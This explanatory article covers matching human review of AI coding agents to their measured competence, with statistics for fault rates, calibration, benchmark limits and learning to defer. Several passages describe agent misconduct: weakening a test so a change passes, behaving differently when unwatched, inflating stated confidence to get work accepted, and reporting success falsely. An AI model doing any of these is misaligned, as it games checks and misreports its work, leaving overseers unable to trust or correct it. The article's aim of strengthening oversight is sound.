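# Matching Supervision to Competence: How It Works, and the Risks of Overload and Over-Reliance

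## What it means to match supervision to competence

Matching supervision to competence means checking a subordinate's work closely where the subordinate often makes mistakes, and lightly where mistakes are rare. The supervisor is whoever checks the work and can correct or stop it, whether a person or an AI model. The subordinate may be a trainee, a robot or an AI system. Senior doctors supervise junior doctors this way, as managers do new staff. The practice is more pressing with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, because they can produce work faster than anyone can read it.

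Suppose a coding agent submits 200 changes a week to a company's software, and its reviewer has time to read 40 of them closely. Which 40 should she read, and what should happen to the other 160?

Suppose 10 of the 200 changes contain a fault, and the reviewer finds 80 percent of the faults in the changes she reads closely. If she picks her 40 changes at random, they will contain about two faults, and she will find 1.6 of them on average. Now suppose she knows that the agent gets 2 percent of its 150 routine changes wrong and 14 percent of the 50 that touch payments or the customer database, which still makes 10 faults. If she reads 40 of those 50, they will contain 5.6 faults on average, and she will find about 4.5. She catches nearly three times as many faults in the same number of hours. More than half the faults still get through, including three in the routine changes, which nobody read.

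So the company has to decide separately what to do with the 160. It could merge them if they pass automated tests, have a second model read them first, skim them, or hold them until someone has time. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the overseer's job in similar terms, as allocating attention for software that pursues goals rather than giving commands, as older software required.

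### The loop

Each week, the reviewer estimates how often the agent gets each kind of change right. She uses this competence estimate to decide how much checking to do. After checking, she revises the estimate based on what she found and starts the next week with the new one.

A person who checks an AI system's work must also have the power to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks call for it. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn of an illusion of control, where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A reviewer who approves 200 changes after reading only 40 is close to that position.

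The same framework separates real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, from systemic oversight, in which a developer watches results across many cases and retrains or redesigns the system. The loop needs both. A reviewer who blocks a bad database change is doing real-time oversight. The estimate changes through systemic oversight, such as noticing that database changes have gone wrong all quarter.

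The last step is the fragile one, because the reviewer learns mainly from what she reads. Her 2 percent figure for routine changes dates from when somebody was reading them, and it becomes less reliable once she stops. The supplier may replace the model behind the agent, or the codebase may change, and the figure will then be out of date. Colleagues also distort the figure when they quietly repair the agent's work before anyone counts the faults, an effect called masking.

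### What there is to adjust

The intensity of supervision depends on how much of the work the supervisor checks, how thorough each check is, and whether the check comes before or after the work takes effect.

Checking a larger share of the work leaves less time for each check. If a close reading takes 30 minutes, a supervisor can read 40 changes closely in 20 hours. Checking all 200 changes in the same time leaves six minutes for each, which may be enough to see that a change matches its description but is probably not enough to find a subtle fault. A supervisor can also check everything at almost no depth. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the old practice of making plant operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention to steady equipment, and notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

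The Patriot air-defence missile is a grim example of why the timing of supervision matters. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes its two modes. In management by consent, an operator must approve a launch. In management by exception, the computer launches unless the operator vetoes it within about 15 seconds. Crews typically left the system in the second mode. In March and April 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and between those two incidents an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that was aiming at him. Cummings and colleagues judge 15 seconds too short to deal with the radar's known false targets and also establish whether an aircraft is friendly. The operator's check still formally came before the launch, but it allowed too little time to be worth much.

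Late checks are usually safer in software because a company can reverse most bad changes after merging them, though a change that deletes customer records is harder to reverse. Whether a late check is enough depends on how much damage a fault can cause before someone finds it, not on the agent's competence.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers met this problem in remote-controlled machinery. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers might share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their report is the source of a ten-level scale of automation, which later writers usually give in roughly this form:

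| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
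| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it judges that necessary |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The two Patriot modes are at levels 5 and 6. The coding agent works at level 5 for the 40 changes that wait for the reviewer's approval, and at level 7 or 8 for any of the 160 that the company merges unread. Matching supervision to competence means choosing a level for each kind of work rather than one for the whole machine.

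In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made the scale more flexible in another way. They split a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and let each have its own level. A coding agent might search the codebase and diagnose a bug without supervision, propose a repair at level 4, and merge it only at level 5. This suits a subordinate with uneven abilities, such as an agent that finds bugs reliably but repairs them clumsily.

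Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had meanwhile raised a problem that no choice of level removes. Designers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable overall. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because if the designer brought in the computer to make up for poor human judgement, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which decisions to accept.

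The argument is strongest at the highest levels of competence, where a matching scheme prescribes the least checking. It is weaker for work that can wait, such as code, than for running a chemical plant. A reviewer who could not have written a code change can still run it, test it overnight, and reject it if it fails.

Later work has mostly supported Bainbridge. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited her paper through case studies in three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017) write that when automation moved people from performing tasks to supervising them, they became less aware of what the system was doing, less vigilant, and complacent, meaning that they checked a trusted system less than they should have.

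### Who changes the setting

Automation is fixed when the designer picks one level and keeps it. The four-step loop changes the level. Engineers call this adaptable automation when the person changes the division of work, and adaptive automation when the system changes it during operation.

*What to Automate* (2013) gives an aircraft autopilot that the pilot can adjust at any time as an example of adaptable automation. A driving-simulator experiment, *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, compared adaptable and adaptive automation. In the adaptable version, the driver pressed a button to change how sharply the steering responded, while in the adaptive version the car changed it according to its position on the road. For the coding agent, an adaptable scheme lets the reviewer exempt documentation changes from review when she sees fit, while an adaptive one exempts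 them automatically after, say, 50 in a row have passed.

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, favour adaptable automation, which a person adjusts much as a manager delegates to staff. They argue that it can improve people's awareness of the situation and balance their workload. But the person must also attend to the setting, and may change it for poor reasons. Bainbridge cites a 1972 observation that operators let the computer do most of the work when their workload was light and overrode it much more often when it was heavy, nearly the opposite of what would have helped them.

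*Teaming with Technology*, a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025 in industrial settings, found that adaptive schemes reliably reduced operators' workload and moderately improved performance and safety. The risks appeared when changes in performance triggered a switch that was opaque or badly timed.

These results apply only partly to competence matching, because most of this research studies automation that adapts to the supervisor's condition, while competence matching responds to the subordinate's record. O'Hara and Higgins, writing for the US nuclear regulator, define adaptive automation as a real-time change in the degree of automation, triggered by conditions such as poor task performance and high operator workload. Bainbridge describes an early scheme, from 1979, that handed decisions to the computer once the operator had one other task waiting, or three if an autopilot was already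 flying. A reviewer's tiredness is a good reason to find her help, but it is no evidence that the agent has improved, so a scheme that lightens checking whenever she falls behind no longer matches supervision to competence. Researchers also have not settled when adaptive automation should add or withdraw support so that the operator stays ready to take back control, as Vogl (2026) notes in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*.

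### Competence and conduct

Competence is whether a subordinate can do a task, while reliability of conduct is whether it will do the task properly when nobody is checking. An electrician may wire one house perfectly while an inspector is there, then cut corners in the next. A coding agent may be able to repair a fault, yet weaken the test that exposed it if that also gets the change accepted. Foster makes a related distinction between functional correctness, the traditional concern of computing, and the behavioural correctness that agents make necessary.

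The distinction matters because a record of checked work measures competence much better than conduct. Let *p* be the share of changes the agent gets right when it expects a review, and *q* the share when it expects none. The reviewer can estimate *p* from the 40 changes she read, but the 160 she didn't read should contain about 160 × (1 − *q*) faults. If *p* and *q* are both 98 percent, that is about three faults. If *p* is 98 percent but *q* is 90 percent, it is 16, and her record would look the same in both cases.

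Reading more changes in the same way does not close that gap, because it only makes her estimate of *p* more precise. It helps to keep the agent from predicting which changes she will open, for instance by choosing some of them at random after it has submitted them. The agent then has no basis for treating those changes differently, so the ones she samples can represent the ones she leaves unopened. However, every routine change she opens takes the place of a riskier one.

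### Too much checking and too little

Reading the other 160 changes closely would take 80 more hours a week, the working time of two additional reviewers. The company would also wait longer for every change, including the large majority with nothing wrong. Extra checking doesn't always improve accuracy, either. Bainbridge reports a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases, so a reviewer who second-guesses a strong subordinate will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Approving long runs of harmless changes also wears down reviewers' attention (approval fatigue) and takes up limited time that they need for the risky changes.

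Too little checking lets faults take effect. It also gives the supervisor less new evidence of the subordinate's competence, so the supervisor is slower to notice when the subordinate gets worse. Cummings and colleagues add that when the level of automation is set too high, people lose manual and mental skills, and diagnosing a failure and taking over is slow and difficult.

A company can see the time spent on checking more easily than the harm from skipping it. Eighty hours of reading appear on a timesheet at the end of the week. A fault in an unread change may surface months later, in a part of the program that nobody connects with the agent, so a manager who looks only at recorded hours and faults will tend to cut the checking.

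## Estimating how competent the subordinate is

The best evidence of an agent's competence is its record of checked work, meaning how many changes of a given kind the reviewer has read closely and how many of those contained a fault. The agent's stated confidence and the reviewer's own impression can also help, but she has to test both against the record before relying on them.

### Updating an estimate from checked work

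Suppose every change of a given kind has the same unknown probability of containing a fault. Before reading any, the reviewer can describe her uncertainty about that fault rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over all rates from 0 to 100 percent whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. These act as counts of imaginary changes she has already checked, *a* faulty and *b* sound, so her initial estimate of the fault rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). When she reads *n* changes and finds *k* faulty, she adds the real counts to the imaginary ones. The new curve is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), and her estimate becomes (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Statisticians call this the Beta-Bernoulli update.

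Say she begins with Beta(1, 1), which treats all fault rates as equally likely, then reads 40 changes to payments or the customer database and finds 4 faults. Her curve becomes Beta(5, 37), with an average of 5/42, or about 12 percent. The fault rate is still quite uncertain after 40 checks, with a 95 percent probability of being between 4 and 23 percent. She starts the next week from Beta(5, 37) and adds that week's counts.

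The 12 percent covers only the faults she found. If she finds 80 percent of the faults in what she reads, the true rate is closer to 15 percent, and a less careful reviewer would underestimate it further. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a scheme in which an agent earns autonomy one skill at a time, with competence measured by the share of outputs that a person corrects. They warn that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) adds that the count should use the agent's work before anyone corrects it, because corrections otherwise mask the agent's faults and inflate the estimate of its competence.

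### How much a clean record supports

If the true fault rate is *e*, the probability of finding no faults in *n* changes is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the fault rate at which this probability is 5 percent. Solving (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *e* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So after 300 checks with no faults, a supervisor can say with 95 percent confidence that the fault rate is under 1 percent, and after 3,000, that it is under 0.1 percent.

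At 40 close readings a week, 300 checks take seven and a half weeks and 3,000 take almost a year and a half, by which time the supplier has probably replaced the model. If reviewers catch only 80 percent of faults, they need 375 and 3,750 checks instead. Finding one fault in 300 checks raises the upper limit on the fault rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that the usual formula for the standard error of a success rate gives zero when an agent has never failed. The estimate then wrongly looks certain, even after only five checks.

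Repeated attempts at one task are weaker evidence of competence than attempts at different tasks. With *M* tasks and *N* attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is (τ² + *s*²/*N*)/*M*, where τ² is the variance in true success rates between tasks and *s*² is the average variance of a single attempt. More attempts at each task shrink only the *s*² term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5. Similarly, 300 clean edits to one configuration file are good evidence of competence at editing that file, but much weaker evidence of competence at configuration changes in general.

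### Different kinds of task

The coding agent's fault rate is 2 percent on routine changes, 14 percent on the risky ones, and 5 percent overall. If half of next quarter's changes touch payments or the database, the overall rate will rise to 8 percent even though the agent's competence hasn't changed.

Real agents are more uneven than this. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 office tasks in five lines of business, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and a program checked whether the company's records ended up correct. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69 percent of attempts in retail and 8 percent in car insurance. A supervisor who relied on its average of 32 percent would have far underestimated it in retail and far overestimated it in car insurance. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating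 Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, measured how much variation in people's survey answers AI predictions left unexplained. The amount differed tenfold across 68 questions.

The obvious remedy is a separate record for each kind of task, but then some records contain only a handful of checks. Partial pooling deals with this by letting the other kinds of task supply the starting curve. If μ is the average fault rate across kinds and τ is its standard deviation between kinds, the starting curve should count for μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1 imaginary checks. With an average of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, that comes to 18 checks, or Beta(0.9, 17.1). The reviewer then adds each kind's own counts:

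| Kind of change | Checked | Faults found | Raw rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log messages | 5 | 0 | 0% | 3.9% |
| Search indexing | 5 | 1 | 20% | 8.3% |
| Payments and database | 200 | 28 | 14% | 13.3% |

Pooling moves the estimates from the two short records a long way towards 5 percent and barely changes the estimate from the long one. When kinds of task resemble each other, τ is small and evidence from other kinds gets more weight.

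A pooled estimate can still be wrong for a new kind of work. Someone who had seen Claude Opus 4.6 in the other four businesses would have expected about 38 percent success in car insurance, nearly five times the actual figure. The pooled estimate is a reasonable place to start, but it deserves little trust until the supervisor has checked some work of the new kind. She must also be able to tell what kind of change she has before anyone reads it. "Changes with subtle timing bugs" would be a very informative category, but she can't tell in advance which changes belong in it.

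### Old records and new versions

A check from last week is better evidence of the agent's current competence than one from last year. The reviewer can account for this by multiplying her old counts by, say, 0.9 each week before adding new ones, so that a check loses half its weight in just under seven weeks.

Forgetting also limits how confident she can become. At 40 checks a week and a factor of 0.9, the weighted total never exceeds 40/(1 − 0.9), or 400. However long the agent goes without a fault, the upper limit on its fault rate never falls below about 3/400, or 0.75 percent. A factor closer to 1 would allow a stronger claim, but she would be slower to notice when the agent got worse.

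Azevedo writes the same idea as a balance between learning and forgetting, in which stale evidence gives way to a starting assumption. If new evidence arrives at rate η and old evidence loses relevance at rate δ, the estimated success rate settles at

(η × true competence + δ × starting assumption)/(η + δ).

With η = 10, δ = 2 and a true competence of 80 percent, a cautious starting assumption of zero gives an estimate of 67 percent, and a neutral one of 50 percent gives 75 percent. If checking falls to a fifth of that level (η = 2), the cautious estimate drops to 40 percent even though the agent's competence hasn't changed. That may be unfair to the agent, but it means trust lapses unless somebody keeps gathering new evidence.

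Weber and Taneja distinguish three reasons an agent's record might worsen: the agent has declined, the expert's own way of working has changed, or the scoring criteria have changed. If the criteria have changed, the remedy is to rescore the old work by the new standard.

Human skills usually change gradually, but a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with a version that had received further training on business tasks. The new version did better on average in all five lines of business, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Its observed success rate rose on 291 of the 507 tasks but fell on 126. Some of these changes are noise, since only 164 were statistically clear. Even so, a better average does not guarantee better results on the particular tasks a company has delegated. A later model is not always better overall, either.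 In tests by Li, Ko and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58 percent of attempts and the older GPT-5.4 in 65 percent.

When a new version of the agent arrives, the reviewer should partially reset the estimate. The reviewer might keep a fifth of the old evidence, so that 200 checks with 28 faults count as 40 checks with 5.6. The estimate stays near 14 percent but becomes much less certain, and the next few weeks of checks can change it quickly. How much to keep depends on the reviewer's judgement of how different the new version is. Discarding everything would lose useful evidence if most of the agent's weaknesses have survived the upgrade.

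### The agent's stated confidence

An agent can attach to each change a probability that it is right. This is useful because an estimate based only on the agent's record would be the same for every change of the same kind. The probabilities are calibrated if they match results, so that about 80 percent of the changes marked "80 percent" turn out to be right.

Suppose the agent gives 60 changes a 95 percent chance of being right and another 40 a 70 percent chance. The reviewer checks all 100 and finds that 54 of the first group (90 percent) and 24 of the second (60 percent) are right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size: 0.6 × 5 points + 0.4 × 10 points = 7 points. The agent is somewhat overconfident, but its confidence is still informative. If the reviewer picks one right change and one wrong change at random,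 the right one has the higher confidence about 71 percent of the time, counting ties as half. This measure, called discrimination or AUROC, would be 50 percent if the agent were guessing.

An agent that gave every change 78 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated on the same work, but its ratings would not help a supervisor decide which changes to read. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and how well the ratings separate correct changes from incorrect ones. Lower is better, and the overconfident agent scores 0.156, compared with 0.172 for the agent that always gives 78 percent.

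Coding agents have done badly on both counts. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs, then asked a second agent built on the same model to inspect each finished repair and estimate the chance it was correct.

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
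| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A supervisor with a record of past results can correct the inflated average. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change how the repairs are ranked, so it couldn't help identify the bad ones. Telling the second agent to look for bugs improved the ranking for Claude and Gemini, though with only 100 tasks the gains could be due to chance.

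In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service tasks and general research tasks. The recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on customer service but not on research, where some of the latest models did worse than their predecessors.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result from five open-weight models. On hard research questions, the confidence an agent stated at the end of its work separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tried exceeded 0.60. Agents often dropped one line of search for another, so their early confidence was about a search they never finished. The gap between 0.85 here and barely above 0.5 for software repairs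 may come from the difference in tasks, since an agent can often confirm a factual answer on a web page, while a repair can look right and still fail a test the agent has never seen.

With results this varied, the reviewer should measure how well her own agent's stated confidence predicts whether its work is correct on her tasks. She can group checked changes by stated confidence and keep a Beta-Bernoulli record for each group, as she does for kinds of task. (Conformal prediction builds on similar records to give formal guarantees.) She should keep checking the highest-confidence group too, because an agent can learn to state high confidence if that gets its work accepted.

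### Reliability from run to run

An agent that repairs a fault once may fail at the same repair the next time. In the office tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of single attempts and in all 20 attempts on 47.5 percent of tasks. If its chance of success had been 66.5 percent on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times out of 20, so its failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks. This helps a supervisor who can learn which tasks those are. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 57.4 percent of single attempts but in all 20 attempts on only 17.6 percent of tasks, so one past success is much weaker evidence about its next attempt than it is for Claude Opus 5.

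Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A single trial is therefore a poor way to choose a subordinate. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models using one sampled run for each of 200 questions, and 29.3 percent of these comparisons ranked the models wrongly.

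A supervisor can run the agent several times and treat disagreement between the runs as a warning. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found useful gains from as few as three runs, but the method cannot detect cases where the agent gives the same wrong answer every time, which made up 5.5 to 10 percent of cases. What she compares also matters. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents, consistency in the number of steps had essentially no relation to similarity between the finished code changes. An agent that always takes about 30 steps may still submit a different repair each time.

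### Why a benchmark score is not an error rate

A company that has just hired an agent has no record of the agent's work, and will be tempted to use a published score instead. One widely quoted measure is the 50 percent time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this is the length of software task an AI solves half the time, with length measured by how long a person would take.

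A 50 percent success rate is far too low for anyone to stop checking. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the length of task that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half the time at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At an 80 percent success rate, the length was only about one hour. Neither number gives the failure rate on ten-minute changes to a payment system.

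The strongest models have since become too capable for the test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so METR doesn't give precise estimates for models beyond that point. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were getting harder to measure. More long tasks would help compare the models, but they still wouldn't give a supervisor an error rate. Even if a model solved all 228 tasks at the first attempt, the supervisor could conclude from the 3/*n* rule only that it fails less than about 1.3 percent of the time on tasks like those.

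Her tasks may also be quite unlike those. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. Even within software, human time is an uneven guide to difficulty. Fithian found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

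A model can rank high on measures of capability and still fall short of an employer's standard. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on its own staff's work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Errors in benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of 50 airline tasks from a customer-service benchmark because those tasks had wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or similar errors.

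A published score is still better than nothing as a starting curve. If an agent gets 95 percent on a benchmark that resembles the job, the reviewer might begin with Beta(0.5, 9.5), which gives the benchmark the same weight as ten checks. After 40 real checks with 4 faults, her estimate of the fault rate would be 9 percent, based mostly on her own company's work.

### The supervisor's impression

Reviewers also judge an agent without counting its faults, and the latest few results tend to dominate that judgment. For example, a reviewer's trust after each change might be 80 percent of her old trust plus 20 percent of the newest result, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If she reads 40 changes, 4 of them faulty, her trust ends at almost 100 percent when the faulty ones come first and about 41 percent when they come last. The Beta-Bernoulli estimate of the fault rate is 12 percent in both cases.

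She discounts old records because recent faults should count for more if the agent may have become better or worse. But this reviewer is in effect judging from about five changes, compared with the 400 that the weekly factor of 0.9 allows, and five are too few to distinguish a decline from bad luck.

People may also judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. Weber and Taneja cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people who watched an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. A reviewer with that tendency would keep checking an agent closely after its record justified checking it less.

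A subordinate can also look more competent than it is. Many failed attempts at the office tasks ended tidily after actions that looked valid, and an agent could report success after updating the wrong record. Appearances can mislead AI supervisors too. In one of the software repairs, Kaddour and colleagues asked a model to estimate the chance of success before any repair existed, and it answered 45 percent because the task depended on a detail it couldn't look up. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82 percent after seeing a plausible repair, but the repair failed.

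Yet a reviewer notices things that the counts leave out. A misspelt variable and a misunderstanding of how the company stores refunds each add one fault to the record, but she knows that the second will happen again. She can test how useful this knowledge is by writing down her own probability for each change before she reads it closely, then calculating her Brier score from the results. If her probabilities score better than those based on the record alone, her judgement should count towards the estimate.

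## Turning the estimate into an amount of checking

A competence estimate gives the reviewer the probability that a change is faulty. Whether she should read the change also depends on how likely she is to catch a fault, how likely she is to damage a change that was fine, and how much time the reading would take.

### The value of one review

Let *p* be the chance that a change contains a fault, *d* the catch rate and *L* the loss if a fault takes effect. If the reviewer repairs whatever she finds, reading the change saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average. Let *f* be the chance that she spoils a sound change, for instance by insisting on a "correction" that breaks it, and *H* the loss when she does. With *c* for the cost of her time, the value of the review is

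*p*·*d*·*L* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*H* − *c*.

Suppose missing an error and spoiling sound work are equally harmful, and ignore the reviewer's time. A weak subordinate gets 20 percent of its work wrong, and the reviewer finds 70 percent of the errors and spoils 2 percent of the sound work. Each review prevents 0.20 × 0.7 − 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.124 errors on average, so 100 reviews prevent about 12. A strong subordinate gets only 2 percent wrong, and the reviewer finds 40 percent of the errors and spoils 3 percent of the sound work. The same calculation gives 0.02 × 0.4 − 0.98 × 0.03 = −0.021, so 100 reviews increase the number of errors from two to about four.

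The catch rate is lower for the strong subordinate because its remaining errors tend to be harder to see. But even a reviewer who found 70 percent of them and spoiled only 2 percent of the sound work would cause a net loss of 0.006 per review, because she would handle 49 sound pieces for every faulty one.

A review breaks even when the error rate is *p* = (*fH* + *c*)/(*dL* + *fH*). For the reviewer who finds 40 percent of errors and spoils 3 percent of sound work, this is 7 percent, so she should not review work with a lower error rate. But if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled piece of work, her break-even point drops to 0.7 percent, and each review of the strong subordinate's work gains 0.051. A low error rate is therefore a reason to stop checking only if missed errors also do little enough harm.

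For the coding agent, suppose a missed fault costs $5,000 in a change to payments or the database and $500 in a routine change. Half an hour of reading costs $50, and the reviewer spoils 2 percent of sound changes, each costing $200 in rework. With a catch rate of 80 percent, reading a risky change is worth 0.14 × 0.8 × $5,000 − 0.86 × 0.02 × $200 − $50, or about $507. Reading a routine change loses about $46, mostly because of the reviewer's time. An automated test that found 30 percent of the faults would save $3 per routine change, so it would still be worth running if it cost a few cents and rarely raised false alarms.

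The formula counts only the effect on the change under review. Reading a routine change also adds to the agent's record and may catch an agent that behaves differently when unwatched. A company might therefore pay for a few random audits of routine changes each week, at $46 each, to check whether the 2 percent figure still holds.

### When people review AI systems

Experiments support the prediction that a reviewer can worsen a strong subordinate's work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In over 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. Where people were better than the AI,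 the combination scored 0.46 standard deviations above people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI alone.

One group of researchers had run the same experiment on several tasks, two of which show how the sign can change:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

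The AI was wrong 27 percent of the time on both tasks, so *p* was the same. With the hotel reviews, people lowered accuracy by 4 points, so they must have changed at least 5.5 percent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes. With the birds, they raised accuracy by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. To set the amount of checking, the supervisor therefore has to estimate both the subordinate's competence and her own at the same work.

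These experiments are an imperfect test of supervision. Most scored accuracy, which counts every mistake equally, but a missed payment fault may do far more harm than a needless correction. Participants usually answered every case, while a supervisor can leave most cases alone and often run a test before overruling anyone. The results also varied widely. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between set options but gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, though the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

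The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two, this time by 0.35. The agents may have made mistakes in the extraction, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the pattern matches the earlier one on an almost entirely different set of studies.

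Human–AI combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the job. The studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, so this only suggests that it is better to make the reviewer fully responsible for some of the 200 changes than to give her a say on all of them. People also seem to have knowledge that they don't use when they react to an AI's answer. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that combinations reliably beat both the person and the AI when a statistical rule merges their independent judgements. A reviewer could keep some of that independence by deciding what a change ought to do before she looks at the agent's version.

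### Learning which cases to pass on

If the reviewer decides a case from scratch and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, *p*·*d* − (1 − *p*)·*f* equals the subordinate's error rate minus her own. Learning to defer trains a model to hand over the cases where that difference is largest.

Earlier methods, known as rejection learning, gave the model a fixed penalty for each case it passed to a human, so it handed over the cases it was least sure of. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the loss from the human's decision on each case. In the paper's example, a model that screens for skin cancer is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse. The model should then keep those cases even though it is unsure of them.

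Suppose, for example, that the model gets 30 percent of unpigmented cases wrong and the doctor 40 percent, while on ordinary cases the model gets 10 percent wrong and the doctor 5 percent. There are 100 cases of each kind, and the doctor has time for 100 in total. Rejection learning sends her the unpigmented cases, which results in 40 + 10 = 50 errors. Learning to defer sends her the ordinary ones, which results in 30 + 5 = 35. The model alone would make 40 errors, so sending the doctor the cases it most often gets wrong is worse than sending her none.

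Madras and colleagues also prove that the two methods are equivalent when the decision-maker is equally accurate on every case. In their tests with simulated decision-makers, including one strongly biased against a group and one who was inconsistent on some groups, learning to defer improved accuracy, fairness or both. To use it, a company needs records of both the reviewer's and the agent's errors for each kind of work, which few companies keep.

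A model trained this way may send the reviewer more cases than she can handle. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) derives the best assignment when each party can take only a fixed share of the tasks. With one person and one model, the person should get the tasks where her advantage over the model is largest, even if she would do better than the model on all of them. This is equivalent to sending her only the tasks where her advantage exceeds a threshold. The method learns the threshold as it assigns tasks, raising it when she has received more than her share and lowering it when she has received less.

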